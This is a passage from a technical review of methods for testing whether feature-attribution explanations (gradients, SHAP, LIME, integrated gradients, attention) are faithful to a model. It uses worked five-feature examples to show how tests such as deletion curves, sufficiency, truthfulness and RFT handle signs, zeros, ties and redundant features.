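An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so removing them in 20 steps changes about 2,500 at a time. For each group, DPC adds up the importance scores and the differences from the baseline separately, then takes the sign of each total. This can make correct slopes look wrong. Suppose a group has two pixels, p = 1 and q = 6, the model is s = 3p − q, and the baseline is 0. The slopes add up to 2 and the differences to 7, so DPC predicts that removing both pixels will lower the model's score, but removing them raises it from −3 to 0. Multiplying each slope by its own difference before adding would give the right prediction, but it would also turn the slopes into contributions.

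Iselborn and his co-authors suggest that this summing may explain the weaker effect on images. Another possible cause is that images with many replaced pixels no longer resemble the training data.

DPC also tests a claim about small changes by making large ones. In Potyka and colleagues' example, the explanation correctly gives a negative slope at x = −0.5. Replacing x with a baseline of 1 raises the output from 0.56 to 0.73, so the directed fall is −0.17, which makes the correct sign look wrong. Iselborn and colleagues propose trying smaller changes in future work.

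Even in a linear model, a correct gradient can look wrong because DPC corrects for the direction in which each feature moves but not for how far it moves. If v were 10 instead of 4 in the two-feature example, the gradient would still rank u ahead of v, although u's directed fall would be 6 and v's would be 10. The gradient's gap would then be negative, even though both slopes are exactly right.

### Can one number compare both kinds of score?

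Some researchers treat one meaning as the right one. Potyka and his co-authors recommend gradients for continuous data, whereas *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes them as unsuitable for showing how individual features affected a prediction. In that paper's regression example, features with a linear effect get a gradient score of about one, whatever their values.

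Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give evidence for distinguishing gradients from gradients multiplied by the input. They trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables and known equations, and used those equations to calculate a separate reference for each type of explanation. Each type matched its own reference better than it matched the others. The signed scores from gradients and from gradients multiplied by the input were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. The references describe the physical system rather than the network, so a mismatch could also mean that the network had learned the wrong dynamics.

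*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that even the units differ, because only a slope is a rate. A single ranking of methods by deletion area or DPC therefore mixes how accurate each method is with whether it measures the same thing as the test.

Reporting two scores helps only if one of them tests contributions. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) score "sensitivity" and "attribution" separately in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, but both scores treat an explanation as a direction in which to move the whole input. For the model x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients correctly gives each feature a contribution of 1. Treated as a direction, these contributions move both features up equally, which leaves the output unchanged, so they get zero on both scores.

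## What happens to features scored zero or not scored at all?

Most faithfulness tests need a score for every feature. If an explanation covers only some of the features, the tester has to decide what to do with the rest, and software often gives them zero. For example, a sample notebook for AIX360, an open-source toolkit for explaining models, creates a list of zeros with one entry per feature, copies in the weights from a LIME explanation limited to four features, and passes the list to a faithfulness metric. This does no harm in the notebook because its dataset of iris flowers has only four features. With a limit of two, the same code would record the other two features as having no effect.

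### Filling the gaps with zeros creates ties

In the five-feature example, filling the gaps with zeros turns the sparse attribution into (4, 0, 0, 0, −3). A deletion test in signed order removes A first and E last, but the explanation doesn't determine the order of B, C and D. If the test removes them in the order B, C, D, the area is −1.4, the same as for the correct attribution. In the order D, C, B, the area is −0.2.

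The tester could instead remove the unscored features after all the scored ones. E then comes second, and the result is much worse. Ranking the zero-filled list by absolute value has the same effect, because zero is the smallest possible absolute value.

| Position of B, C and D | Best area | Average area | Worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and E | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| After A and E | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

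For comparison, a random order of all five features averages 2. The same two correct scores can therefore look perfect or barely better than random.

Shanklin and colleagues assume a fixed rule for breaking ties, which makes a result repeatable but can still favour one explanation by accident. For example, a sorting program that keeps tied features in their original order would give the sparse attribution a perfect −1.4, only because B comes before C and D in the list. Averaging over random orders of the tied features avoids this.

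Tests that use the sizes of the scores treat each added zero as a prediction that removing the feature won't change the model score. Removing B lowers the model score by 2 and removing D raises it by 1, so the infidelity for single-feature removals is (2² + 1²) / 5 = 1. This is worse than the 0.72 of the overstated attribution, which contains an actual error. Testing only A and E would give an infidelity of 0, but then an explanation could get a perfect result by scoring a single feature correctly. Testers who do this should also report how many features the explanation covers.

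Some explanation methods set scores to zero. LayerCAM, which makes heat-maps from a network's internal layers, replaces negative values with zero, so a zero may represent evidence against the output. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, a study of networks that predict angles and rotations, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) use a variant of LayerCAM that makes separate maps from the positive and negative values and combines them. Their deletion test removes between 10% and 90% of the pixels. If half the pixels in a heat-map scored exactly zero, every step of such a test beyond 50% would depend on how the software broke ties.

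A tie can also be deliberate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are so strongly correlated that a model could rely on any of them, no ranking of those features can be faithful, complete, and stable when the model is retrained. It reports that the most important feature changes in 68% of 77 public datasets, and it suggests reporting interchangeable features as tied. An ordinary deletion test has to remove one of the tied features first, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate tie from missing scores that software has filled with zeros.

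### Cut-offs ignore everything below them

With a cut-off of two features, every attribution that ranks A and B highest has a comprehensiveness of 6, the same as the correct attribution. This is true whether it gives C, D and E their correct scores, gives them all zero, or leaves them out.

Tests with cut-offs are still common. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations. It tests the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens from LIME and a version of SHAP. The results don't depend on the order of the tokens in the bottom half, where a signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against the output.

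Some papers on images report the highest score the model reaches as a test restores parts of the image. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports this maximum alongside the full insertion and deletion areas, and *Less is More* (2025) averages the highest confidence reached within a limited region. In the five-feature example, the maximum is 7, and every ranking that starts with A and B reaches it. The measure can show that an explanation has found a small region that strongly supports the output, but it doesn't assess the rest of the ranking.

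The cut-off can also vary with the explanation. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) considers both a fixed number of features and an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule keeps the highest-scoring features until their share of the total attribution reaches a threshold. The absolute values of the correct scores add up to 10, so a threshold of 80% would keep A, E and B, which together have 90%. The paper proves that the number of selected features tends to stay the same across repeated runs if the scores vary little. But two methods may select different numbers of features for the same input, which makes their results harder to compare.

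### Sufficiency can reward leaving out counter-evidence

Keeping only features A and B gives a sufficiency of −4, where lower is better. Adding E, the strongest evidence against the output, raises it to −1, so the more informative explanation scores worse.

| Features selected | Model score if only these remain | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | 4 |
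| A and E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 7 | −4 | 6 |
| A, B and E | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The sparse attribution selects A and E. Dropping its correct score for E would improve both measures. A negative comprehensiveness value means that the model became more confident after the selected words were removed. DeYoung and colleagues remark that this would be counter-intuitive if those words were the reason for the prediction. That is reasonable for a rationale that contains only supporting evidence. But when an attribution includes negative scores, removing a feature that counts against the output should make the model more confident.

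*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses a version of sufficiency in which higher values are better and the maximum is 1. It counts any rise in probability as a fall of zero, as Zhao and Aletras later did in their soft tests, so selected words that give a higher probability than the full text get 1. This removes the reward for leaving out counter-evidence but does not penalise the omission. In the five-feature example, with the model score in place of the probability, A and B would get 1 with or without E.

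Their study also shows that an explanation can score well on sufficiency without selecting any words. They used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks, and a model that predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. For one harmless comment, an empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Carton and his co-authors therefore rescaled sufficiency so that an empty rationale gets 0 and the full text gets 1, and Zhao and Aletras later did this too. On the rescaled measure, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

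An explanation can score poorly on sufficiency without having selected the wrong words. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compared models that saw the whole input with models that saw only a rationale. Seeing the whole input raised accuracy by 5–12% on a set of commonsense questions, but by only 1% on a dataset whose annotators had been told to write self-contained rationales. A question that requires reasoning may have no short part that is enough to answer it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that researchers use sufficiency to rank attribution methods, but the meaning of a high or low score by itself remains vague. In its experiments, good sufficiency scores did not predict whether rationales would help a model classify texts.

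### Omitted features can cancel or replace each other

A tester can check whether an explanation has left out anything important by removing all the omitted features at once, but this fails if their effects cancel. For example, if an explanation selects only B and C, removing A, D and E together leaves the score at 3, so the explanation appears to have left out nothing important.

Removing the omitted features one at a time would reveal these effects, but it misses features that can replace each other. Suppose either A or B is enough to add 6 to the score:

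s = 1 + 6 × max(A, B) − 1D − 3E

The full input still scores 3. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score to −3. When infidelity is measured by removing one feature at a time, the attribution (0, 0, 0, −1, −3) gets a perfect 0, although its scores for A and B imply that both are neutral. The Shapley values, (3, 3, 0, −1, −3), split the credit equally between A and B but have an infidelity of 3.6.

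Carton and colleagues found a real case of this in the Wikipedia data. One comment contained two personal attacks, and the human annotators had marked only one. The marked words had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other attack kept the prediction unchanged by itself. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness might conclude that the model had ignored the marked words.

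One study detects redundancy by hiding words from a rationale at random and plotting how sufficiency and comprehensiveness change. Sufficiency should stay high until most of the words are hidden if they can replace each other, but should fall after only a few are hidden if they matter only in combination. The rationales for the study's three classification tasks contained more redundancy, while those for its three tasks that compare a text with a claim or question contained more dependence between words. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests attributions on inputs built to contain a redundant pair of features, and gives a lower score to a method that credits only one of them.

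Redundancy also makes it unclear what a zero means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between a feature that a model does not depend on anywhere and one that has no effect near a particular input. In the redundant model, C never affects the score. A has no effect while B is present, but changes the score by 6 when B is absent. A zero for A is correct if it describes only the effect of changing A alone on this input, and wrong if it means that the model does not use A. The paper also defines statistical versions of irrelevance. Two copies of the same measurement may both carry information about an outcome, yet neither adds any once the other is known.

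### Tests aimed at the features left out

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposed a direct check of the zeros, called *non-sensitivity*. It counts two kinds of mismatch: features that score zero although the model uses them, and features that have a nonzero score although the model does not use them. The best result is zero. In the original five-feature example, the correct attribution has no mismatches and the shifted attribution has one, for C. The sparse attribution has two after zero-filling, for B and D.

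The check was tried on a formula with six variables, two of which had no effect. The gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients had no mismatches, while random scores had two. This is an easy test for the three gradient methods, because the gradient for a variable that does not appear in a formula is always zero.

To find the unused features, the test varies each feature while holding the others fixed. In the redundant model, it would count both A and B as unused. The attribution that gives them both zero would have no mismatches, and the Shapley values would have two. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that process documents, uses a version of the test for groups of features. This version perturbs each group, measures how much the output varies, and divides the number of mismatches by the number of groups so that results are comparable across inputs of different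 lengths. Putting redundant features in the same group would keep the test from counting them as unused, but the tester would first have to know which features are redundant.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also defined *effective complexity*, the smallest number of top-ranked features a tester can hold fixed while varying all the others without much changing the prediction. This allows the omitted features to have small effects, and the test can detect redundancy because it varies them together. On one news excerpt, the effective complexity was 17 words for the gradient, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 6 for integrated gradients. When the researchers replaced all the other words with random ones, the predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases, respectively, so the six words from integrated gradients did about as well as the longer selections.

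#### Adding noise or looking for the smallest change

*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations, includes the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU). This test perturbs the features outside the top k and measures how much the predicted probability changes. A smaller gap means a better score. Continuous features are perturbed with random noise, and the final result combines several values of k.

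*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the smallest change to the omitted features that makes the model predict a different class. The explanation scores better when this change is larger, because the prediction is then harder to change while the selected features stay fixed. The change is found with a modified adversarial attack, a method for fooling a classifier with small alterations to its input.

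Both tests avoid the cancellation problem in an additive model. Suppose the five features can take any value and the model predicts positive when its score is above 2. The table below compares three explanations by the features they omit. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the last column gives the distance to the point where the score falls to 2.

| Selected | Omitted | Size of change if all omitted features are removed (low is good) | Average size of change with noise (low is good) | Smallest change that reaches the threshold (high is good) |
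|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, D and E | 4 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| A and E | B, C and D | 1 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| B and C | A, D and E | 0 | 4.1 | 0.20 |

The removal test favours the explanation that picks B and C, which is the worst of the three. The noise and smallest-change tests both favour the one that picks A and E, the two features with the largest effects in either direction. This is because random noise does not consistently push A, D and E in ways that cancel, and an adversarial attack searches for changes that reinforce each other. Neither test checks whether the explanation's signs are right.

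The results depend on the size of the perturbation. Rawal and colleagues criticise the corresponding test of important features, using an example model that relies on only one of two features. Small perturbations did not clearly favour the explanation that chose the right feature, and large ones tended to produce unrealistic inputs. They argue that choosing a suitable size would require knowing the right explanation in advance. PGU has the same difficulty, because small noise may leave the prediction unchanged even when the explanation omits an important feature.

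The smallest-change test doesn't require choosing a noise level, but its scores can be close together. For a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, a LIME explanation covering about 10% of the pixels scored 0.630, while a plain square of the same size in the centre of the image scored 0.615. The difference is only about 2%, so this example is weak evidence that the test can identify a good explanation.

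### Comparing explanations of different lengths

An explanation can get a higher c-Eval score by selecting more features. If it selects the whole image, nothing is left to change and its score is infinite. Vu and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of similar size, usually the top 10% of features. Comprehensiveness has a similar bias, since removing more words usually weakens the prediction more.

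Fixing the number of items is not enough when the items have different sizes. Language-model explanations may score single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans. The top item is then one token, two tokens or more. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, match the number of tokens instead:

1. Take the top k pairs of spans and count the different tokens they contain.
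2. Select as many top-ranked single tokens as that count.
3. Select top-ranked token pairs until they contain the same number of different tokens.
4. Remove or keep each selection and record whether the model's prediction changes.

Span and single-token explanations are compared using the same number of tokens, so if the top pair of spans contains five tokens, the single-token explanation also gets five. The random baseline selects the same number on average. In experiments with two language models on SNLI and FEVER, single-token explanations did better on comprehensiveness and span explanations did better on sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also matches token counts this way.

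Matching explanations on the amount of text they select does not test everything they contain. A score for a pair of tokens describes their interaction, but the test uses it only to decide which tokens to select. A span may also include words that make it readable but have little effect on the model. Those words count toward its five-word limit, while a single-token explanation can fill the same limit with the five strongest words.

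#### Rules have no ranking

Anchor explanations are if-then rules, such as "if the text contains this word, the model will predict 'machine-written' in 70% of cases". Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) compared them with SHAP and LIME in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. Because a rule does not rank its words, they removed the words in random order. To test stability, they converted each rule into a list with 1 for the words in the rule and 0 for all others, which is another case of zero-filling.

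Another test used documents that mixed sentences from human-written and machine-written texts. If the detector classified a document as machine-written, the explanation should point to a machine-written sentence. For SHAP and LIME, the test checked only the highest-scoring word. For a rule, it calculated the share of its words that came from the right kind of sentence. SHAP and LIME could therefore get full marks with one correct word, while a rule needed every word to be correct, so this test did not compare the methods on equal terms. SHAP did best on all the automated measures, and neither LIME nor the rules consistently beat the other.

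### What should a short explanation claim?

People can consider only a few factors at once, and a rejected applicant wants to understand one decision, not the whole model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that a few features can accurately explain some of a complex model's decisions. Their example is an applicant with a job and a bank account but no credit history. If changing the credit history alone would reverse the rejection, that factor is enough to explain it.

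They measure this with the *Sparse Explanation Value*, the smallest number of features that must change to reverse a decision. One version replaces the applicant's values with typical ones, and the other replaces a typical person's values with the applicant's. In another of their examples, the applicant rents a home, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The typical person has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a bachelor's degree.

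Giving the typical person the larger loan is enough to make the model predict a high risk. For the model to predict a low risk for the applicant, they would need both the smaller loan and a change in housing or education. "The loan is too large" therefore correctly explains, with one factor, how a typical case becomes high-risk, but it would mislead the applicant about how to reverse the decision. An explanation that names the loan and housing is also correct, but it does not mean that education has no effect, since changing the loan and education would also reverse the decision.

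Anyone who presents a short list of features as an explanation should say what the list means. Shanklin and colleagues note that it can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that those features are enough to support it. Neither meaning implies that the omitted features have no effect on the prediction.

Explanations in the form of rules are easier to check because they specify which inputs they cover. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define a version of sufficiency as the probability that another input that fits the explanation gets the same prediction. If the explanation for labeling a photograph "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, the model should give other photographs with zebras the same label. The test uses inputs that occur in practice instead of replacing everything outside the explanation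 with a baseline.

In the original five-feature example, suppose again that the prediction is positive when the score is above 2, and that every combination of present and absent features is equally common. The rule "A is present" gives a positive prediction in 75% of the cases it covers, failing when B is absent and E is present. The rule "A and B are present" gives a positive prediction in every case it covers, because the lowest possible score is then 3. It is fully faithful as a claim about the decision, even though it leaves out E, which lowers the score by 3. The shorter rule's 75% would rise if E were rarer, so Dasgupta and his co-authors recommend testing faithfulness again whenever people use a system on a different population.

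## Which tests check the sign and the zeros of every feature?

Two tests compare every score in an attribution, including the zeros, with how the model responds to that feature. *Truthfulness* counts the scores that correctly predict the direction of the response. *Ranked Faithful Truthfulness* (RFT) also uses the strength of the response and the feature's rank in the attribution. Unlike deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, both tests rate the shifted attribution worse than the correct one.

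### Raising and lowering each feature

Truthfulness comes from *Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022), first posted in 2020. The test imitates a curious user who changes one entry at a time to see whether an explanation holds. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same researchers, gives an example. A bank rejects a woman's loan application because it scores 70 and the minimum is 75. According to the explanation, the $1,000 income of her co-applicant, a friend, had a small influence. She replaces the friend with her mother, who earns $1,200, and expects a slightly higher score. The score stays at 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful.

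The test raises each feature slightly, then lowers it slightly, and leaves all the others unchanged. The expected response depends on the feature's score:

| Score | When the feature goes up, the output should | When the feature goes down, the output should |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | rise | fall |
| Negative | fall | rise |
| Zero | stay the same, within a tolerance | stay the same, within a tolerance |

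A score passes only if both responses match, and the result is the share of scores that pass:

truthfulness = number of scores that pass / number of features

The tolerance prevents a score of zero from failing because of a trivial change in the output. It is 0.01 by default in *Altruist* and 0.0001 in the later paper.

For tabular data, the published algorithm draws the size of each change from a normal distribution with the feature's own standard deviation, so a typical change is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. These changes, which the researchers call small, are much larger than the tiny ones that define a gradient. For images, the test lightens and darkens a patch. For text, it can only remove a word, so it uses just the last column of the table.

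In one experiment in *Altruist*, a model gave a banknote an 81% probability of being fake, and LIME gave the variance feature a negative score. Raising the variance from 0.38 to 0.74 increased the probability to 93%, and lowering it to 0.02 reduced the probability to 56%. A negative score implies the opposite changes, so the score failed the test. It could still be correct as a contribution, because 0.38 is slightly below the average variance of 0.43.

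### Truthfulness on the five-feature example

The features in our example are either present or absent, so we can only remove them, as we would words. We assign zero to every feature that the sparse attribution leaves out.

| Feature | Model score after removal | Correct | Shifted | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | falls by 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | falls by 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| C | stays the same | pass | fail | pass |
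| D | rises by 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| E | rises by 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| **Truthfulness** | | **5/5** | **2/5** | **3/5** |

One formula in the 2022 paper is more lenient than the paper's decision table. Under the formula, a positive score passes if the output moves in the right direction, stays the same, or moves in the wrong direction by less than the tolerance. The shifted attribution's score of 5 for C would then pass, raising its result to 3/5. But in the paper's worked example, a positive score fails because the output did not change when the feature went down.

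The published results seem to follow the lenient formula rather than the decision table. On a set of brain-scan reports with about 48 words each, integrated gradients gave almost every word a non-zero score. When the tolerance rose from 0 to 0.0001, the average number of failures fell from 21.2 to 4.3. Under the decision table, a wider tolerance could not reduce failures among non-zero scores, because more responses would count as no change. In these experiments, the test therefore caught wrong zeros but usually accepted a non-zero score for a word with no effect.

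### Results on real models

Mollas and colleagues first tested the weights of linear models, which should all pass. They all did on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, satellite images of hurricane damage, an average of 0.51 out of about 30 patches failed with the recommended settings, and 1.29 failed with the strictest.

These failures come from pixels that are already close to the maximum brightness. Suppose a patch has three pixels with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 and weights 0.2, 0.05 and −0.35. The average weight is negative, so brightening the patch should lower the output. Adding 0.2 to each pixel would lower it, but the third pixel cannot go above 1. The weighted sum therefore rises from −0.125 to −0.11, so a correct negative score fails the test.

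This check is easy to pass for a linear model, because raising a feature with a positive weight always raises the model's output. Passing is harder for neural networks. The next table shows the average number of failures on one network per dataset as a share of all scores.

| Scores | Engine sensors | Credit card applications | Satellite images | Brain-scan reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29% | 37% | 61% | 9% |
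| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 53% | 36% | 52% | 9% |
| LIME | 82% | 54% | 70% | 9% |
| Random | 60% | 47% | 65% | 11% |

LIME did worse than random scores on every dataset except the brain-scan reports, and the pattern was the same for a second, more complex set of networks. On the sensor data, LIME failed 82% of the time, so its signs were informative but mostly reversed for this test, and flipping all of them would probably have improved the result. The low failure rates on the brain-scan reports are less impressive because even random scores pass 89% of the time there.

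The settings strongly affect the results. On the satellite images, integrated gradients had 4.0 failures per image with weak changes and a tolerance of 0.01, but 20.6 with strong changes and no tolerance. The methods' ranking is more stable. Integrated gradients did better than LIME under every setting on three datasets, but on the brain-scan reports it did better with no tolerance, equally well at 0.0001 and slightly worse at 0.001. Mollas and colleagues recommend changes of normal size and a tolerance of 0.0001, because lenient settings barely separate the methods.

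### Using the test to build better explanations

*Altruist* is also the name of a system that applies the test to several explanations of the same prediction. It keeps the explanation with the fewest failures, leaves out the scores that failed and presents the reasons for its choices as a debate. In the paper's example, a model predicts from a student's age, weight and height whether a conference will accept his paper. LIME gives his weight a small positive score. This score fails the test, so Altruist shows the student only the scores for age and height. If he challenges one of these, the system replies that it raised and lowered the feature and the model responded as expected.

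The successor to Altruist, which the journal version of the 2022 paper, *Truthful meta-explanations for local interpretability of machine learning models* (2023), calls *MetaLion*, combines scores from different methods:

1. Run the test on every score from every method.
2. Sort the features by how much the output changed on average when they went up and down.
3. For the feature with the largest change, take the passing score with the largest absolute value.
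4. Continue down the list, choosing passing scores that are no larger than the previous one where possible.
5. Give a feature zero if none of its scores passed.

MetaLion's explanations had 66% fewer failures than the explanations it combined, and 64% fewer than three other ways of combining them. MetaLion selects scores using the same test that counts the failures, so these reductions are not independent evidence that its explanations are better. Removing one of its four sources, a list of random numbers, raised failures on the credit card data from 1.36 to 2.37 per explanation, almost as much as removing LIME did (2.60). MetaLion seems to gain mainly from having more signs to choose from.

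The last step also turns wrong signs into wrong zeros. Every score that MetaLion copies has passed the test, so any remaining failures must be zeros. The journal version reports how many non-zero scores the explanations contain, and subtracting this from the number of features gives the number of zeros:

| Dataset | Zeros per explanation | Failures per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engine sensors | 2.9 | 2.8 |
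| Credit card applications | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Brain-scan reports | 6.6 | 0.5 |

Mollas and colleagues suggest that replacing failed scores with zero is most likely correct. On the first three datasets, almost every zero was wrong, because the model's output changed when the feature did. Leaving these features unscored, as Altruist does, would avoid claiming that they have no effect.

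### Ranked Faithful Truthfulness

A wrong sign on a trivial word costs as much truthfulness as a wrong sign on the most important one. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, addressed this with RFT, a metric for language models. It replaces one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and gives each token i a value v(i), depending on the sign of its score:

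- positive score: v(i) = probability for the full text − probability without i
- negative score: v(i) = probability without i − probability for the full text
- zero: v(i) = −|probability for the full text − probability without i|

A correct sign therefore earns the size of the change, and a wrong sign loses it. A zero can only lose. RFT divides each value by the token's rank r(i), where rank 1 has the largest absolute score, and averages over the n tokens:

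RFT = [v(1)/r(1) + v(2)/r(2) + … + v(n)/r(n)] / n

Multiplying by the size of the score would also give important tokens more weight, but it would erase the penalty for a wrong zero.

In the five-feature example, with the model score in place of the probability, each feature's value divided by its rank is:

| Feature | Correct | Shifted | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.52 |
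| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| E | 1.50 | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| **RFT** | **1.28** | **0.83** | **0.94** |

No other attribution gets more than 1.28 on this model. The formula has no rule for ties, so for the sparse attribution we averaged over all orders of B, C and D. The individual orders give results from 0.92 to 0.97.

A wrong zero lowers RFT less than a wrong sign does, because zeros always rank last. Changing E's score from −3 to 3 lowers RFT from 1.28 to 0.68, but changing it to zero lowers RFT only to 0.93. A false non-zero score may not lower RFT at all. If C had a score of 0.5, it would still rank last and RFT would still be 1.28, whereas truthfulness would fall to 4/5.

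#### Explanations with only negative scores

Attention weights are normally positive. To allow negative scores, Mylonas and colleagues also tried skipping the step that turns a transformer's raw attention values into positive weights. When they averaged attention over the model's layers in the standard way, many of the explanations contained only negative scores.

For BERT, a widely used language model, these explanations were ranked last of ten techniques on every dataset by RFT, but not by a measure based only on ranking. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the version without positive weights agreed slightly better with the words people had marked as evidence than ordinary attention did (0.433 against 0.411), but its RFT score was lower (−0.074 against 0.246).

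The penalty is less severe for explanations with only positive scores, because the most influential words usually support the predicted class. In our example, the shifted attribution, with five positive scores, has an RFT of 0.83. Subtracting 5 from every correct score instead makes them all negative and gives an RFT of 0.44, although both attributions score 2/5 on truthfulness. Ordinary attention can't produce negative scores, yet it had a slightly better average rank than LIME, which can.

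#### Agreement with human rationales

To support the new metric, Mylonas and colleagues compared it with an older *faithfulness score*, the fall in probability when only the highest-scoring token is removed. They used five datasets in which people had marked the relevant words or sentences. For each explanation method, they calculated its average on each metric and its agreement with the human markings, then measured how closely the averages correlated across methods.

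| Model | Correlation with human markings, faithfulness score | Correlation with human markings, RFT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version | 0.79 | 0.84 |

RFT had the higher correlation on four of the five datasets for each model and tied on the fifth. But the human markings have no signs, and the measure of agreement depends only on how an explanation ranks the words, so the comparison can't show whether RFT's penalty for wrong signs is justified.

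Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators marked also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. In one hate-speech post, Mylonas and colleagues found that removing two words the annotators had not marked lowered the model's probability.

Choosing explanations by RFT did not bring them closer to the human markings either. The researchers' scheme allows 784 ways to combine BERT's 12 layers and 12 attention heads into an explanation. Picking the combination with the highest RFT for each text gave an average rank of 2.4 out of ten on RFT, against 5.6 for one fixed combination per dataset. The fixed combination did better on agreement with people, with an average rank of 2.4 against 3.6.

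### Neither test checks the size of a score

Truthfulness gives 5/5 to the scores (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), which have the right signs but give four different effects the same size. It also gives 5/5 to the overstated attribution, whose score for B is almost twice B's real effect. RFT falls from 1.28 to 1.25 for the overstated attribution, but only because B's score of 3.9 moves it ahead of E. If B's score were 2.9, RFT would still be 1.28.

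In a real example from the satellite images, MetaLion gave two patches similar scores, 0.20 and 0.24, and both passed. Brightening or darkening the first patch changed the predicted probability of damage by 0.4 percentage points. For the second, the average change was about 12 points, nearly 30 times as large. The test altered the second patch almost four times as much, but after adjusting for that, the model was still about eight times as sensitive to it.

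Such errors appear to be common. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices and wine quality. They shifted the two highest-scoring features by the same amount and checked whether the ratio of the two changes in output roughly matched the ratio of the scores. The ratios did not match in 33% to 70% of cases. On the house prices, the highest-scoring feature moved the prediction more than the lowest-scoring one in 94% of cases, so the methods were much better at ordering features than at measuring the relative sizes of their effects. Part of SHAP's error may come from the test itself, because an equal shift measures slopes, whereas SHAP's scores also depend on how far each feature is from its baseline.

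### The meaning of a sign depends on the type of data

For text, the truthfulness test removes the feature, so it checks contributions. For tables and images, it checks slopes, as does the Directed Prediction Change test from Iselborn and colleagues, so a correct contribution can fail. *Altruist* acknowledges that SHAP does not assume the output rises steadily with a feature, but argues that users read SHAP scores that way.

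In the paper's logistic regression results, the model's own weights never failed on any of three datasets, but 37%, 52% and 24% of SHAP's scores did. These failure rates do not show that SHAP described the model wrongly, because a feature's correct contribution can have the opposite sign to its weight.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found a similar split in October 2026.

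This 2026 study altered 116 features inside a language model and measured importance and direction separately. For a linear classifier, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects but at −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction. This may again be because weights are slopes and the other scores are contributions.

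Some features fail the test whether their score is positive or negative. If the model score is x² and x is 0, raising and lowering x both increase the output, so a score of either sign fails one half of the test. A score of zero also fails unless the changes are small enough to stay within the tolerance. Random forests cause a different problem because their output changes in steps. A small change to a feature may not reach the next step, and a non-zero score then fails under the decision table even if the feature matters. On the banknote data, between 78% and 92% of scores for a random forest failed for every explanation method. The journal version warns that the test is unsuitable for models with poor probability estimates, such as decision trees.

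The test also assumes that if the output moves as expected at the two altered values, it does so everywhere in between. Mollas and colleagues chose two values to save computation and suggest checking intermediate ones in future work. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) applies a similar test to explanations written in words. It moves an image model's internal features in steps towards and away from the direction that corresponds to a text. If the explanation is faithful, the score of the predicted class should rise one way and fall the other.

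### Changing one feature at a time misses interactions

In the version of our example where A and B can replace each other, the attribution (0, 0, 0, −1, −3), which gives neither any credit, scores 5/5 on truthfulness. The Shapley values, (3, 3, 0, −1, −3), score only 3/5. RFT also wrongly scores the first attribution higher, at 0.70 versus 0.42 when we average over ties.

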